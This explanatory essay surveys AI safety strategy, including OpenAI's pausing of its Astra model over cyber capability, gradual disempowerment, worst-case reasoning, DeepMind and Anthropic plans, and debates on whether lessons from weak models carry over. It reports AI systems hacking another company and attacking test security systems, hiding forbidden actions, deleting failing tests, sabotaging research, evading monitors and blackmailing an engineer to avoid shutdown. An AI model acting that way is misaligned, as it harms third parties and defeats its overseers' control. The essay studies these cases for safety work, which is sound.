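The clearest case of a company changing course over a threshold came in August 2026. On the 7th, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities.

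Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described more drastic steps. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

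OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, so the threshold explains only part of the decision. One was the results for Astra. The other was a security incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the two-week pause followed this incident and gave the company time to secure its training systems. The restrictions of 7 August were a direct response to the possible Critical rating. The large run had to wait for new safety and security requirements, which were partly a response to both the rating and the incident, and it restarted on 28 August.

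Anthropic also paused some work that summer, but in response to incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models after three incidents. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) added that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. So a company can slow down without a threshold once something has visibly gone wrong, but a threshold can prompt action before then, as it did on 7 August with a model that had not yet attacked anyone.

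By September OpenAI was confident that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In experts' tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

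The December result from the UK's AI Security Institute gave the rating some independent support. Both Astra models succeeded on the institute's hardest simulated network, which the institute considers consistent with a Critical rating for each. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which matters for the "net new" criterion because almost any criminal could afford it. However, the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

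*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. The evidence that Astra is much more capable than its predecessor is very strong. One of the two definitions of Critical requires that a model can attack "many" well-protected critical systems, and whether Astra can do this is more a matter of judgment. But a model needs to meet only one of the definitions, and the institute's result is better evidence for the other, which concerns carrying out a whole attack from a broad goal.

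OpenAI acted almost four months before the institute published its result. If OpenAI had waited for that kind of confirmation, the threshold would have been useless as an early warning. "We cannot rule it out" was a sensible standard for a temporary restriction, since the company could lift it if further tests were reassuring.

It is less clear that OpenAI met its framework's requirement to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, which complied only if those controls were already adequate. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current one.

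OpenAI's case for releasing Astra also relied partly on how the model behaved. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it shows what Astra tends to do, which is harder to establish than what it can do. A company can use a threshold to decide when it needs such evidence, but not how much is enough.

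### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI also tracked its models' ability to persuade people until April 2025. It dropped the category even though recent models had already reached "medium" risk on the scale it was then using, as Axios noted in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

Persuasion is easy enough to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion also seems clearly to meet the "net new" criterion, because a company can run such a system for millions of people at once.

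OpenAI said only that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and pointed to its definition of severe harm. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't refute that. Giving more to charity than one intended is not a catastrophe, and the path from persuasive chatbots to thousands of deaths would depend on elections, governments and many other people's choices. An analyst could describe such a path, but would struggle to say what score on a persuasion test should stop a release.

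OpenAI also argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. It said it would continue to study persuasion, ban the use of its products for political manipulation, and investigate misuse. This is a fair argument for using different tools but a weaker one for no longer setting a threshold. OpenAI could have done all of this and still tracked persuasion, which would have shown the public how fast the ability was growing.

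Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and included a section on harmful manipulation.

### Slow losses that cross no threshold

Some threats are hard to detect with any test of a single model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, governments and companies will need people less and have less reason to respond to what people want.

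Each step could be reasonable for whoever takes it. A company might replace its staff because its competitors have, and a government might let an AI system decide on benefits because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. The effects can also reinforce one another, for example if companies that have grown rich from AI use the money to influence the laws that govern them. None of this requires a misaligned AI in the usual sense, since every system could be doing what its owner asked.

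A state that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes is a partial precedent, since it can often ignore its citizens. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. People might likewise vote to share the gains from AI, and could use AI to understand and defend their interests. That is a reason for hope, though it depends on people acting while their votes and work still give them influence.

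Gradual disempowerment meets some of OpenAI's five criteria. It is severe and new, and it might be irremediable, although it isn't instantaneous. It fails overall because no test of a model closely tracks it. Suppose that each of 20 releases led people to make 3% fewer of the important decisions in their society. No single release would look alarming, but by the end people would be making about 46% fewer of those decisions (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46).

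Governments could still measure the trend across society. They could track the share of national income that goes to workers, or how many official decisions a person actually reviews, and agree to act if either figure fell below a set level. They would have to set that level high enough to act early, because people would find it harder to make a government keep its promise as their influence declined.

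## Which scenarios give research the most effect

A limited number of researchers have to divide their time among slow disempowerment, a sudden takeover and a criminal with a very capable model. More research could change the outcome a great deal in one scenario and hardly at all in another, so the most likely scenario isn't necessarily the best one to work on. Many researchers start from something close to the worst case, for several reasons.

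### Five reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris set out these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), after noticing that he had confused two of them. Each supports a different reply to someone who calls a scenario far-fetched.

Sometimes an adversary is searching for flaws. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap that all ten miss. Shlegeris would agree with the critic that disastrous plans are unusual among all possible plans, but would add that the AI is selecting for them. The critic then has to show that nothing is searching for flaws, that no flaws exist, or that they are too hard to find.

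In other cases nobody is searching for a bad option, but most of the options are bad. Training isn't meant to produce a dangerous AI, but if most of the AIs that would do well in training are misaligned, it will probably produce one of those. The reply to "that is far-fetched" is to disagree and argue about what share of those AIs are misaligned. If half of them were aligned, we would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

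Shlegeris had confused these two reasons, and the difference between them matters. Suppose an AI's safeguards have a thousand equally likely flaws and a researcher removes 900 of them. The danger falls by nine-tenths if only an accident could trigger a flaw. But a misaligned AI looking for one still has a hundred to choose from, so in that case the researcher has gained very little.

Researchers may also assume the worst because they want a general solution. The cryptographers who invented public-key encryption asked how two people could communicate privately even if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Most messages have no such eavesdropper, but a method that works against one also works against someone who reads less, and the reverse isn't true. Shlegeris gives a similar case from alignment, in which researchers look for training methods that would work without tools for inspecting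 a model's internals. They expect to have some tools but want an alternative to relying on them. They agree with the critic that the situation is surprisingly bad, but think they should try to solve it anyway unless someone convinces them that their assumptions make it impossible.

Cryptographers usually also assume that the eavesdropper has limited computing power, to keep the problem solvable. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every possible 128-bit key would take about ten billion billion years, so a key of that length is secure enough for anyone. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try them all at once. Public-key encryption can't be secure against such an eavesdropper, who could work out the private key from the public one. The one-time pad is secure even then, but it requires a random key as long as the message, which the sender and recipient must share secretly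 in advance.

Cryptography usually assumes an eavesdropper who can intercept every message but has limited computing power. An AI researcher who copies this assumption without the limit ends up with a scenario of unbounded capability, and may be working on a problem that has no solution.

Someone can also focus on a bad scenario because they think research would make the most difference there, while agreeing with the critic that things will probably go better.

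The last reason is that many small risks can add up. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible, and that it seems a good idea to stamp out all of them. If each had a one in a thousand chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5%. Removing any single scenario barely changes that total, so this is mainly an argument for precautions that take little effort and deal with many scenarios at once.

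Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with a simpler distinction between reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to focus on the cases where they do. An adversary, or a set of mostly bad options, is a reason to believe it. Even an optimist can focus on the bad cases, either to find a general solution or because work on them has the most effect. So when a paper assumes a hostile AI, that is poor evidence that the researchers expect one.

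### The slope of the success curve

One reader complained that Shlegeris's essay gestures at the argument about leverage without expounding it. The argument needs only a little mathematics. Let x be the amount of progress that alignment researchers have made by the time it matters, and d the difficulty of the problem, measured in the same units. Suppose the chance of success, P, is a logistic function of the difference, which means that it follows an S-shaped curve:

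P = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − d))

When progress equals difficulty, P is 50%. If progress falls far short, P is close to zero, and if progress far exceeds difficulty, P is close to 100%. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success:

P / (1 − P) = e^(x − d)

One more unit of progress therefore multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, whatever the difficulty. But multiplying tiny odds by 2.7 adds little to the probability, and neither does multiplying odds that are already excellent. The amount that a small piece of progress adds is the slope of the curve, found by differentiating P:

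slope = e^−(x − d) / (1 + e^−(x − d))² = P × (1 − P)

The slope is 0.25 at P = 0.5, about 25 times the slope of 0.0099 at P = 0.01 or P = 0.99. Similarly, an extra hour of revision is most useful to a student on the borderline between passing and failing.

Shlegeris concludes that people who put the probability of doom below 50% should focus on worlds worse than they expect, and that people above 50% should focus on worlds better than they expect. He thinks this is basically why many prominent alignment researchers, whose estimates are well below 50%, study surprisingly bad scenarios. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in a dialogue about computer security, in which one character thinks a careless project is so unlikely to produce a secure system that helping it make small improvements isn't worth her time.

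Here is an example with three possible worlds. The probabilities are invented.

| World | Probability of this world | Chance of success in it | Slope | Probability × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0040 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.0750 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0030 |

The last column adds up to about 0.082, and the middling world accounts for 92% of that sum. The hard world accounts for about two-thirds of the total probability of failure but less than 4% of the effect of research. If the hard world's probability stayed at 30%, the middling world would still contribute more to the effect of research unless its probability fell below about 1.2%.

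### What the calculation leaves out

The overall chance of success in this example is about 55%. Putting that figure directly into the formula would give a slope of almost 0.25, three times too high, because much of the 55% comes from the easy world, where research hardly matters. Someone who thought alignment was equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible would also put the chance of success at about 50%, but small amounts of research would have almost no effect in either case.

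To work out where their research would help, a person therefore needs to estimate how likely each level of alignment difficulty is, as well as their overall p(doom). *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) illustrates these levels with a graph by Chris Olah. evhub considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones, and a single probability can't express both views.

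The slope also measures only the effect of small advances. In the hard world, the odds are 99 to 1 against success, which puts researchers about 4.6 units short of an even chance (e^4.6 ≈ 99). A breakthrough worth 4.6 units would raise the chance of success by 49 percentage points in either world, from 1% to 50% in the hard one and from 50% to 99% in the middling one. A breakthrough twice as large would raise it by about 98 points in the hard world but only about 50 in the middling one. So researchers with a realistic chance of a very large advance have good reason to aim it at the hard world.

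The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, is looking for an advance of roughly this kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the method ARC hopes to develop. Researchers would detect structure as it forms in a model during training, use it to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, and train the model to lower that estimate, all without first seeing a catastrophic failure. Ordinary testing can't do this. If a model failed on one input in a billion, ten million random tests would have only about a 1% chance of catching it. If ARC's method worked, it would help in hard worlds as well as middling ones.

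The calculation also changes if one solution could work in several worlds. The table treats research as equally useful in every world. Suppose one method would work in all three worlds, and another only in the easy and middling ones. For the same amount of progress, the general method is worth 0.082 per unit and the narrower one 0.079. If the general method takes more than about 4% extra effort to produce the same progress, the narrower one is the better choice. A cryptographer can often justify the harsher assumption because a general solution takes a manageable amount of effort, but in alignment it may take several times as much effort as a narrower one.

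Finally, the table counts only research, but in the hard world a halt to AI development might work where research would not. Suppose the effort needed for a tenth of a unit of research could instead go into campaigning for a halt, and that an effective halt would prevent failure. The research is worth 0.0082. Counting only the hard world, the campaign is worth 0.3 × 0.99 × the increase in the chance of a halt, so it is the better choice if it raises that chance by more than about 2.8 percentage points. If the halt's benefits in the other worlds also count, 1.8 points are enough. These figures don't include the downsides of a halt, which could be large in the easy world, where people would give up the benefits of advanced AI to avoid a very small danger.

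A long halt could also make research more valuable by giving researchers time to cover some of the 4.6 units that separate the hard world from an even chance. A low slope justifies putting little of today's research effort into the hard world, but not leaving that world out of the plan.

### Too many convenient assumptions

A pessimist who follows the logistic argument will work on scenarios that are better than the one they expect. In 2022 Yudkowsky warned against doing this again and again. He described people who assume something convenient because their work would otherwise be hopeless, then do the same at the next difficulty, until they are planning for a world that has little to do with the real one.

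If someone makes seven assumptions, each with an even chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all seven hold is less than 1%. In the example, that would be enough to make the hard world a better target for research than the middling one. People can easily miss this if they adopt the assumptions one at a time and never multiply their probabilities.

A convenient assumption can also make a plan harmful. A company that assumes early systems won't scheme might let its AI do alignment research with little checking. If the AI does scheme, the company will be worse off than if it had done nothing. Karnofsky's planning method also rests on an assumption that he expects to be partly wrong, but he states it openly, so people are less likely to forget that it is an assumption.

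Each added pessimistic assumption also makes a scenario less probable, but this usually does less harm because a method that works under harsh conditions will often work under mild ones. Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies more to plans that need several things to go right than to the cryptographer's kind of pessimism.

### Anthropic's three kinds of future

In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company divided the possible futures by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe:

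- **Optimistic:** Existing methods are already largely good enough. The main dangers are misuse and the effects of things like widespread automation and shifts in power between countries.
- **Intermediate:** Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** Nobody can control an AI that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

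Anthropic hoped above all to improve outcomes in intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research was most likely to have "an outsized impact". This is an informal version of the logistic argument. It distinguished "medium-easy" scenarios, where improving its existing training methods would achieve a lot, from "medium-hard" ones, which would need something more ambitious.

In a pessimistic scenario, it planned to use research differently, to gather evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of dangerous AI. Research could be very valuable in this way even if it can't make AI safe. In the three-world example, evidence that raised the chance of a halt in the hard world by three percentage points would be worth slightly more than a tenth of a unit of progress in all three worlds.

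That part of the plan relies on somebody recognizing the pessimistic scenario in time. Anthropic warned that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists, and concluded that people should act as if they may be in the pessimistic scenario unless they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. Anthropic's later trouble with ambiguous test results suggests that evidence for or against the scenario could be hard to get.

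### Interpretability research with a deadline

In 2023, Anthropic thought mechanistic interpretability was its most promising approach to the medium-hard scenarios. This research tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. Anthropic hoped it would reveal whether an AI was really aligned or only appeared to be in every test. The company called the work a "big, risky bet", but thought it would be nearly impossible to distinguish these two cases any other way.

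Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explained this shift on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Until the past year, the team had concentrated on fully understanding how models work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

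Recent models are part of the reason for the change. People can monitor an AI by reading its written reasoning, but this works less well if the AI does more of its thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people investigating these incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

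Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team shifted its focus from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to whether advanced AI goes well, and it measures its progress with experiments.

A deadline can justify this kind of change even for someone who still thinks full understanding would be extremely useful. Suppose a researcher sees a 60% chance that the decisive systems will arrive before a five-year project is finished, but expects an 18-month project to finish in time. The five-year project is then the better choice only if, once completed, it would be more than 2.5 times as useful as the 18-month one (1 / 0.4 = 2.5). If the chance is 90%, it would have to be more than ten times as useful.

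The change has a drawback. The 2023 plan relied on interpretability for the harder cases, in which an AI passes every other test, and monitors that aren't reliable enough to be a primary defence can't yet handle those cases. Lindsey's team hasn't abandoned the problem, since it still does basic research on how models think and generalize. But with two leading teams now working towards nearer goals, an extra researcher on the long-term one may make more difference than before, at least if a lack of people was part of what slowed progress on it.

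### What Google DeepMind defers

Google DeepMind's researchers made their choice of scenarios unusually explicit in a long technical plan. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for "Exceptional AGI", an AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. For several kinds of danger, they say which form their approach covers and which they leave for later:

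| Covered now | Deferred |
|---|---|
| Concepts and abilities moderately beyond human understanding | New dangers from superintelligence |
| An AI that turns out to pursue a different goal in an unfamiliar situation | "Goal drift", in which powerful reasoning or learning during use changes an AI's goals |
| AI that improves AI by doing research much as people do | AI that edits its own weights |

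They also leave out gradual disempowerment and similar risks, because these would each need their own approach and often depend on new norms or institutions.

Shah and colleagues accept that people must prepare for severe harms before they happen. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to use theoretical analysis to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. But precautions against a danger that nobody understands yet may be useless or counterproductive. So Shah and colleagues work on dangers that could arise from foreseeable improvements in AI, and defer the others until there is more evidence about the abilities involved. Their methods therefore need to work only for the next several steps in capability, not for an AI with unlimited capability.

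Deferring some dangers relies on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI won't make large jumps in general ability without large increases in computing power or research effort. Progress can still be fast without such jumps. If AI research became ten times faster, a danger that would have arrived in five years could arrive in six months. Shah and colleagues therefore expect to have time for the deferred dangers only if safety research speeds up as well.

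They deferred addressing goal drift partly because the models of early 2025 seemed much too weak at learning new concepts during use. They recommend monitoring this ability so that people notice when the danger becomes more plausible. This monitoring is essential to the plan because models have changed a great deal since then, and the reason for waiting could stop applying.

The plan also relies on AI to help with later safety research through a process called bootstrapping, in which researchers align one generation of AI, which then helps to align the next. Monitoring and restricting a misaligned AI isn't enough for this, because an AI that can't cause severe harm may still not try its best, and could sabotage new research in ways that are hard to detect. Someone who expects AI to do most of the later work therefore has a strong reason to make sure the first AIs capable of safety research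 are trustworthy, because their work will affect every generation after them.

### What people can leave to later AI

AI can already do some alignment research well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in another model. Each AI researcher read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and used the model's scores on safety tests to improve the method. The best methods greatly reduced the failures while largely preserving the model's other abilities, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, but their methods did less well than the AI researchers'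 best. Starting the AI researchers off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

All ten failures have public tests that can show whether a method works. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and contrast them with tasks such as finding what a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, where people may not notice a mistake. Their result is good evidence that people can soon leave much of the measurable work to AI, but little evidence about the work that Wentworth worries about, where a wrong answer looks right. Human researchers will probably make more difference there, or in defining a vague danger precisely enough for AI to measure it.

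In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask the same question about problems beyond alignment. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that later AI could help solve many of the resulting problems. But people can't leave a problem to later AI if the problem arises, or the opportunity to solve it passes, before that AI exists.

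MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion of space shows how an opportunity could pass. A country or company with a temporary lead might claim most of the resources beyond Earth and turn its lead into lasting dominance. Settlement of other star systems could follow soon after. The minimum energy needed to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep them indefinitely. A later AI could perhaps design a much fairer way to share them, but by then it might be impossible to enforce. An international agreement would have to come early enough for other countries to intervene against anyone who broke it.

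Whether to wait depends on how much better the later AI would be. If people have a 20% chance of solving a problem now, and AI would have an 80% chance in three years, waiting is better as long as there is more than a 25% chance that the problem can still be solved then. Often people can do some work now and leave the rest for later. The possibility of an AI takeover doesn't affect this comparison much, because a takeover would probably undo the work in either case. It does make such problems less important overall, but someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should still value work on them about 40% as much as someone who puts it at 1%, if they agree about everything else.

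A more serious objection to waiting is that people might not follow good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people surrounded by very persuasive AI could become more stubborn and sceptical of arguments in general. If an AI would find the right answer 80% of the time, but people would believe it only a quarter of the time, it would give them no better than the 20% chance they have today.

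## Whether evidence from weaker systems tells us about stronger ones

Most plans for the near-human period rely on lessons from AI that people can still stop. Shah and colleagues want each generation of AI to help align the next, and Shlegeris wants to study how plotting begins in AI that is too weak to win. Yudkowsky expects such lessons to fail on the first AI that could take over. If he is right, much of this work is of little use, and good behaviour by today's models is hardly any evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

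It would be convenient to avoid the question by working out mathematically what a very powerful AI would do, without building one.

### What a mathematical model would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, asked what such a model would have to contain. They considered the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. They call this "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They deliberately consider an AI with unbounded capability to pursue its goal, and take no position on whether such an AI is possible or whether the hypothesis is true.

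They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Even quite an inaccurate model could test Bob's argument, as long as the Moon in it moves. A model with a stationary Moon would predict a landing whether or not Bob was right.

The argument for extinction has four steps, and each requires something of the model:

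| Step in the argument | What the model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values exactly, because ideas like "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics | Such ideas can't be basic parts of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource | The AI can alter or dismantle nearly everything | Software for virtual conferences, whose parts are inert |
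| Extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and environment | Some outcome represents human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
| Restrictions on the AI fail if it is powerful enough | The AI has at least one of four ways around them | A copy of Earth built in the game Minecraft |

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the four ways with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something its designers never thought of, such as finding a way to "hack" the human mind.

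Two more conditions apply whatever the argument is. Someone must have designed the model to be a reasonably accurate picture of the thing they are studying. Chess is a good model of chess, but not of a war between medieval kingdoms. And a team of outstanding experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is one. Experts can do this for some kinds of poker. They can't do it for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. (A model that fails only this last condition could still be useful for experiments.)

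These conditions are hard to meet all at once because every condition except solvability tends to make the model harder to solve. A robot moving around a board of 100 squares can be in only 100 situations, so a student could find its best route by hand. If the robot can also dismantle any square, each square may be intact or not, and the number of situations rises to 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³². Mathematicians can often solve very large problems by finding shortcuts, but the other conditions make shortcuts harder to find. For instance, if "happy" isn't a basic part of the model, nobody can simply look up whether an outcome is good for people.

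So we may not be able to find a proof, and a direct experiment would require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

If they are right, we would expect to lack a rigorous demonstration whether or not the danger is real, so the lack of one is poor evidence that the danger is imaginary. Many simple models are also irrelevant to the question. The models in the dispute over Turner's theorem, which consist of two rooms and a shutdown state, contain no outcome that represents extinction, so no result from them could settle whether the danger is real.

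But it doesn't follow that extinction is likely, or that nobody can learn anything about it. Kovarik and colleagues say only that every suitable model may be too hard to solve, and they haven't proved it. Their conclusion also concerns an AI without limits, while people can readily test whether a particular AI model can break into a particular network. The paper suggests dividing the question into parts and studying each with a simpler model, much as Alice could measure the Moon's speed without launching anything. This would help a great deal if what people learn about the parts still holds when a much stronger system combines them.

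### The dragon and the first critical try

In the discussion under MIRI's 2025 essay, Yudkowsky explains why he doubts this by comparing AI to a growing dragon. The dragon's owners can learn a lot safely while it is a baby, but once it can burn down the city, what they have learned must work the first time. He thinks the same holds for a hundred dragons whose owners each believe theirs is loyal.

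Shlegeris agreed that nobody could remove all the risk, but Yudkowsky was making the much stronger claim that lessons from weaker systems would probably fail on stronger ones. A difference between the test and real use matters only if it affects whatever makes the safety method work. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia too. Yudkowsky therefore has to explain why an AI's ability to take over would make the methods fail, not just point out that people can test them only on AI without that ability.

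Paul Christiano makes a similar distinction in a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects replies to Yudkowsky and Soares. ("Foom" is slang for an AI explosively improving itself.) Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky complained that optimists usually deny that there is a first critical try. Another commenter answered that the more thoughtful optimists, including Christiano and Carlsmith, accept that there is one.

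Yudkowsky gave rough numbers to show why he expects failure. Suppose two dozen things change between the AIs whose failures people can survive and the first one whose failure they can't. Twelve appear earlier in milder form, and researchers notice them. Researchers imagine another six and create them to test their methods. They don't foresee the last six. Two-thirds of their methods survive those six, but one-third fail, and everyone dies. His examples of changes include AI becoming smarter than any individual human, AI becoming smarter than humanity, and each generation of AI writing the next.

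These numbers are only illustrative, but the argument depends heavily on how many changes researchers miss. If each unforeseen change has the same independent chance of breaking a method, a two-thirds chance of surviving all six implies about a 6.5% chance of failure per change. Suppose that safety requires five methods, all of which must work, and that they fail independently. The chance that all five work is then about 13% with six unforeseen changes and about 71% with only one.

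One commenter objected that a good plan wouldn't need every method to work. If several monitors watch an AI for bad intentions, and people switch it off when any one of them raises an alarm, it should be enough for two-thirds of the monitors to keep working. If each of five monitors independently has a two-thirds chance of working, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. But an AI trying to evade them would look for a weakness they share, so they might well fail together. The objection also applies better to monitoring than to training, because a developer can easily add another monitor but has no backup if training gives the AI the wrong aims.

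Shlegeris saw no reason to expect as many as two dozen changes, since machine learning doesn't normally have many large discontinuities. When Yudkowsky asked him whether he expected the changes to arrive far enough apart that only one thing would go wrong at a time, Shlegeris said he definitely didn't.

MacAskill, also quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks the comparison between people and a strong superintelligence leaves out the crucial period, when each AI could help people align a slightly stronger one. Smaller steps should each change fewer things, but there will be more of them. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Dividing the problem into steps therefore helps only if each step is much safer than a single large one.

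Both sides have reason to worry about one change in particular: an AI may know whether it has a real opportunity to take over. Another participant in the discussion under MIRI's essay compared this to a satellite that runs one set of code in "test mode" and another in "launch mode", when engineers can test only the first. Crash tests are good evidence about ordinary cars because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the ones tested, and a car doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

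Shlegeris accepts that this would be a serious problem if the AIs were working against people. They would behave well until they could win, so people would see the problem only when it was too late. If the AIs weren't working against people, he sees much less reason for a safety method to fail just as they became able to win. He therefore wants people to become confident that AIs aren't their adversaries before any AI could win. That seems the right goal, but observing good behaviour won't be enough to reach it.

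### What people could notice and what they do notice

Yudkowsky pointed out that safety methods were already failing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting tests its code failed instead of fixing the code, and nobody had halted AI development in response. Shlegeris replied that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted this kind of cheating years earlier, so it was a poor example of a surprise. He believed it had since become less common, even though models had become more capable. He also thought researchers could have used much weaker models to discover most of the strange phenomena seen so far.

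Yudkowsky called this irrelevant, since people can die from a problem they could have noticed but didn't. One example is the space shuttle Challenger, which a commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* mentions. Seals in one of its boosters got too cold before launch and let hot gas escape, which destroyed the shuttle. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights.

Shlegeris was discussing whether trial and error could work if AI progressed gradually and researchers were thoughtful. He expects real companies to be "wildly more reckless" than that. Yudkowsky thinks trial and error would fail whether researchers are careful or reckless, but he noted that the difference matters for policy. If researchers could solve the problem with a couple of extra years but won't get them, the world might be able to provide those years with less sacrifice than a worldwide halt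 would require.

Shlegeris also suggested that researchers practise for the next level of capability by making a model's training reward cruder, so that cheating is easier, and seeing whether their remedies still work. He thought the results would probably carry over to somewhat stronger models, especially if the AI wasn't trying to sabotage the experiment.

### Alignment training that carried over

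In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour that a model learns in one kind of situation carries over to another. They started with fictional situations like the one in which Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the main comparison, they tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time, averaged over the three.

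Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on situations so close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of automated checks.

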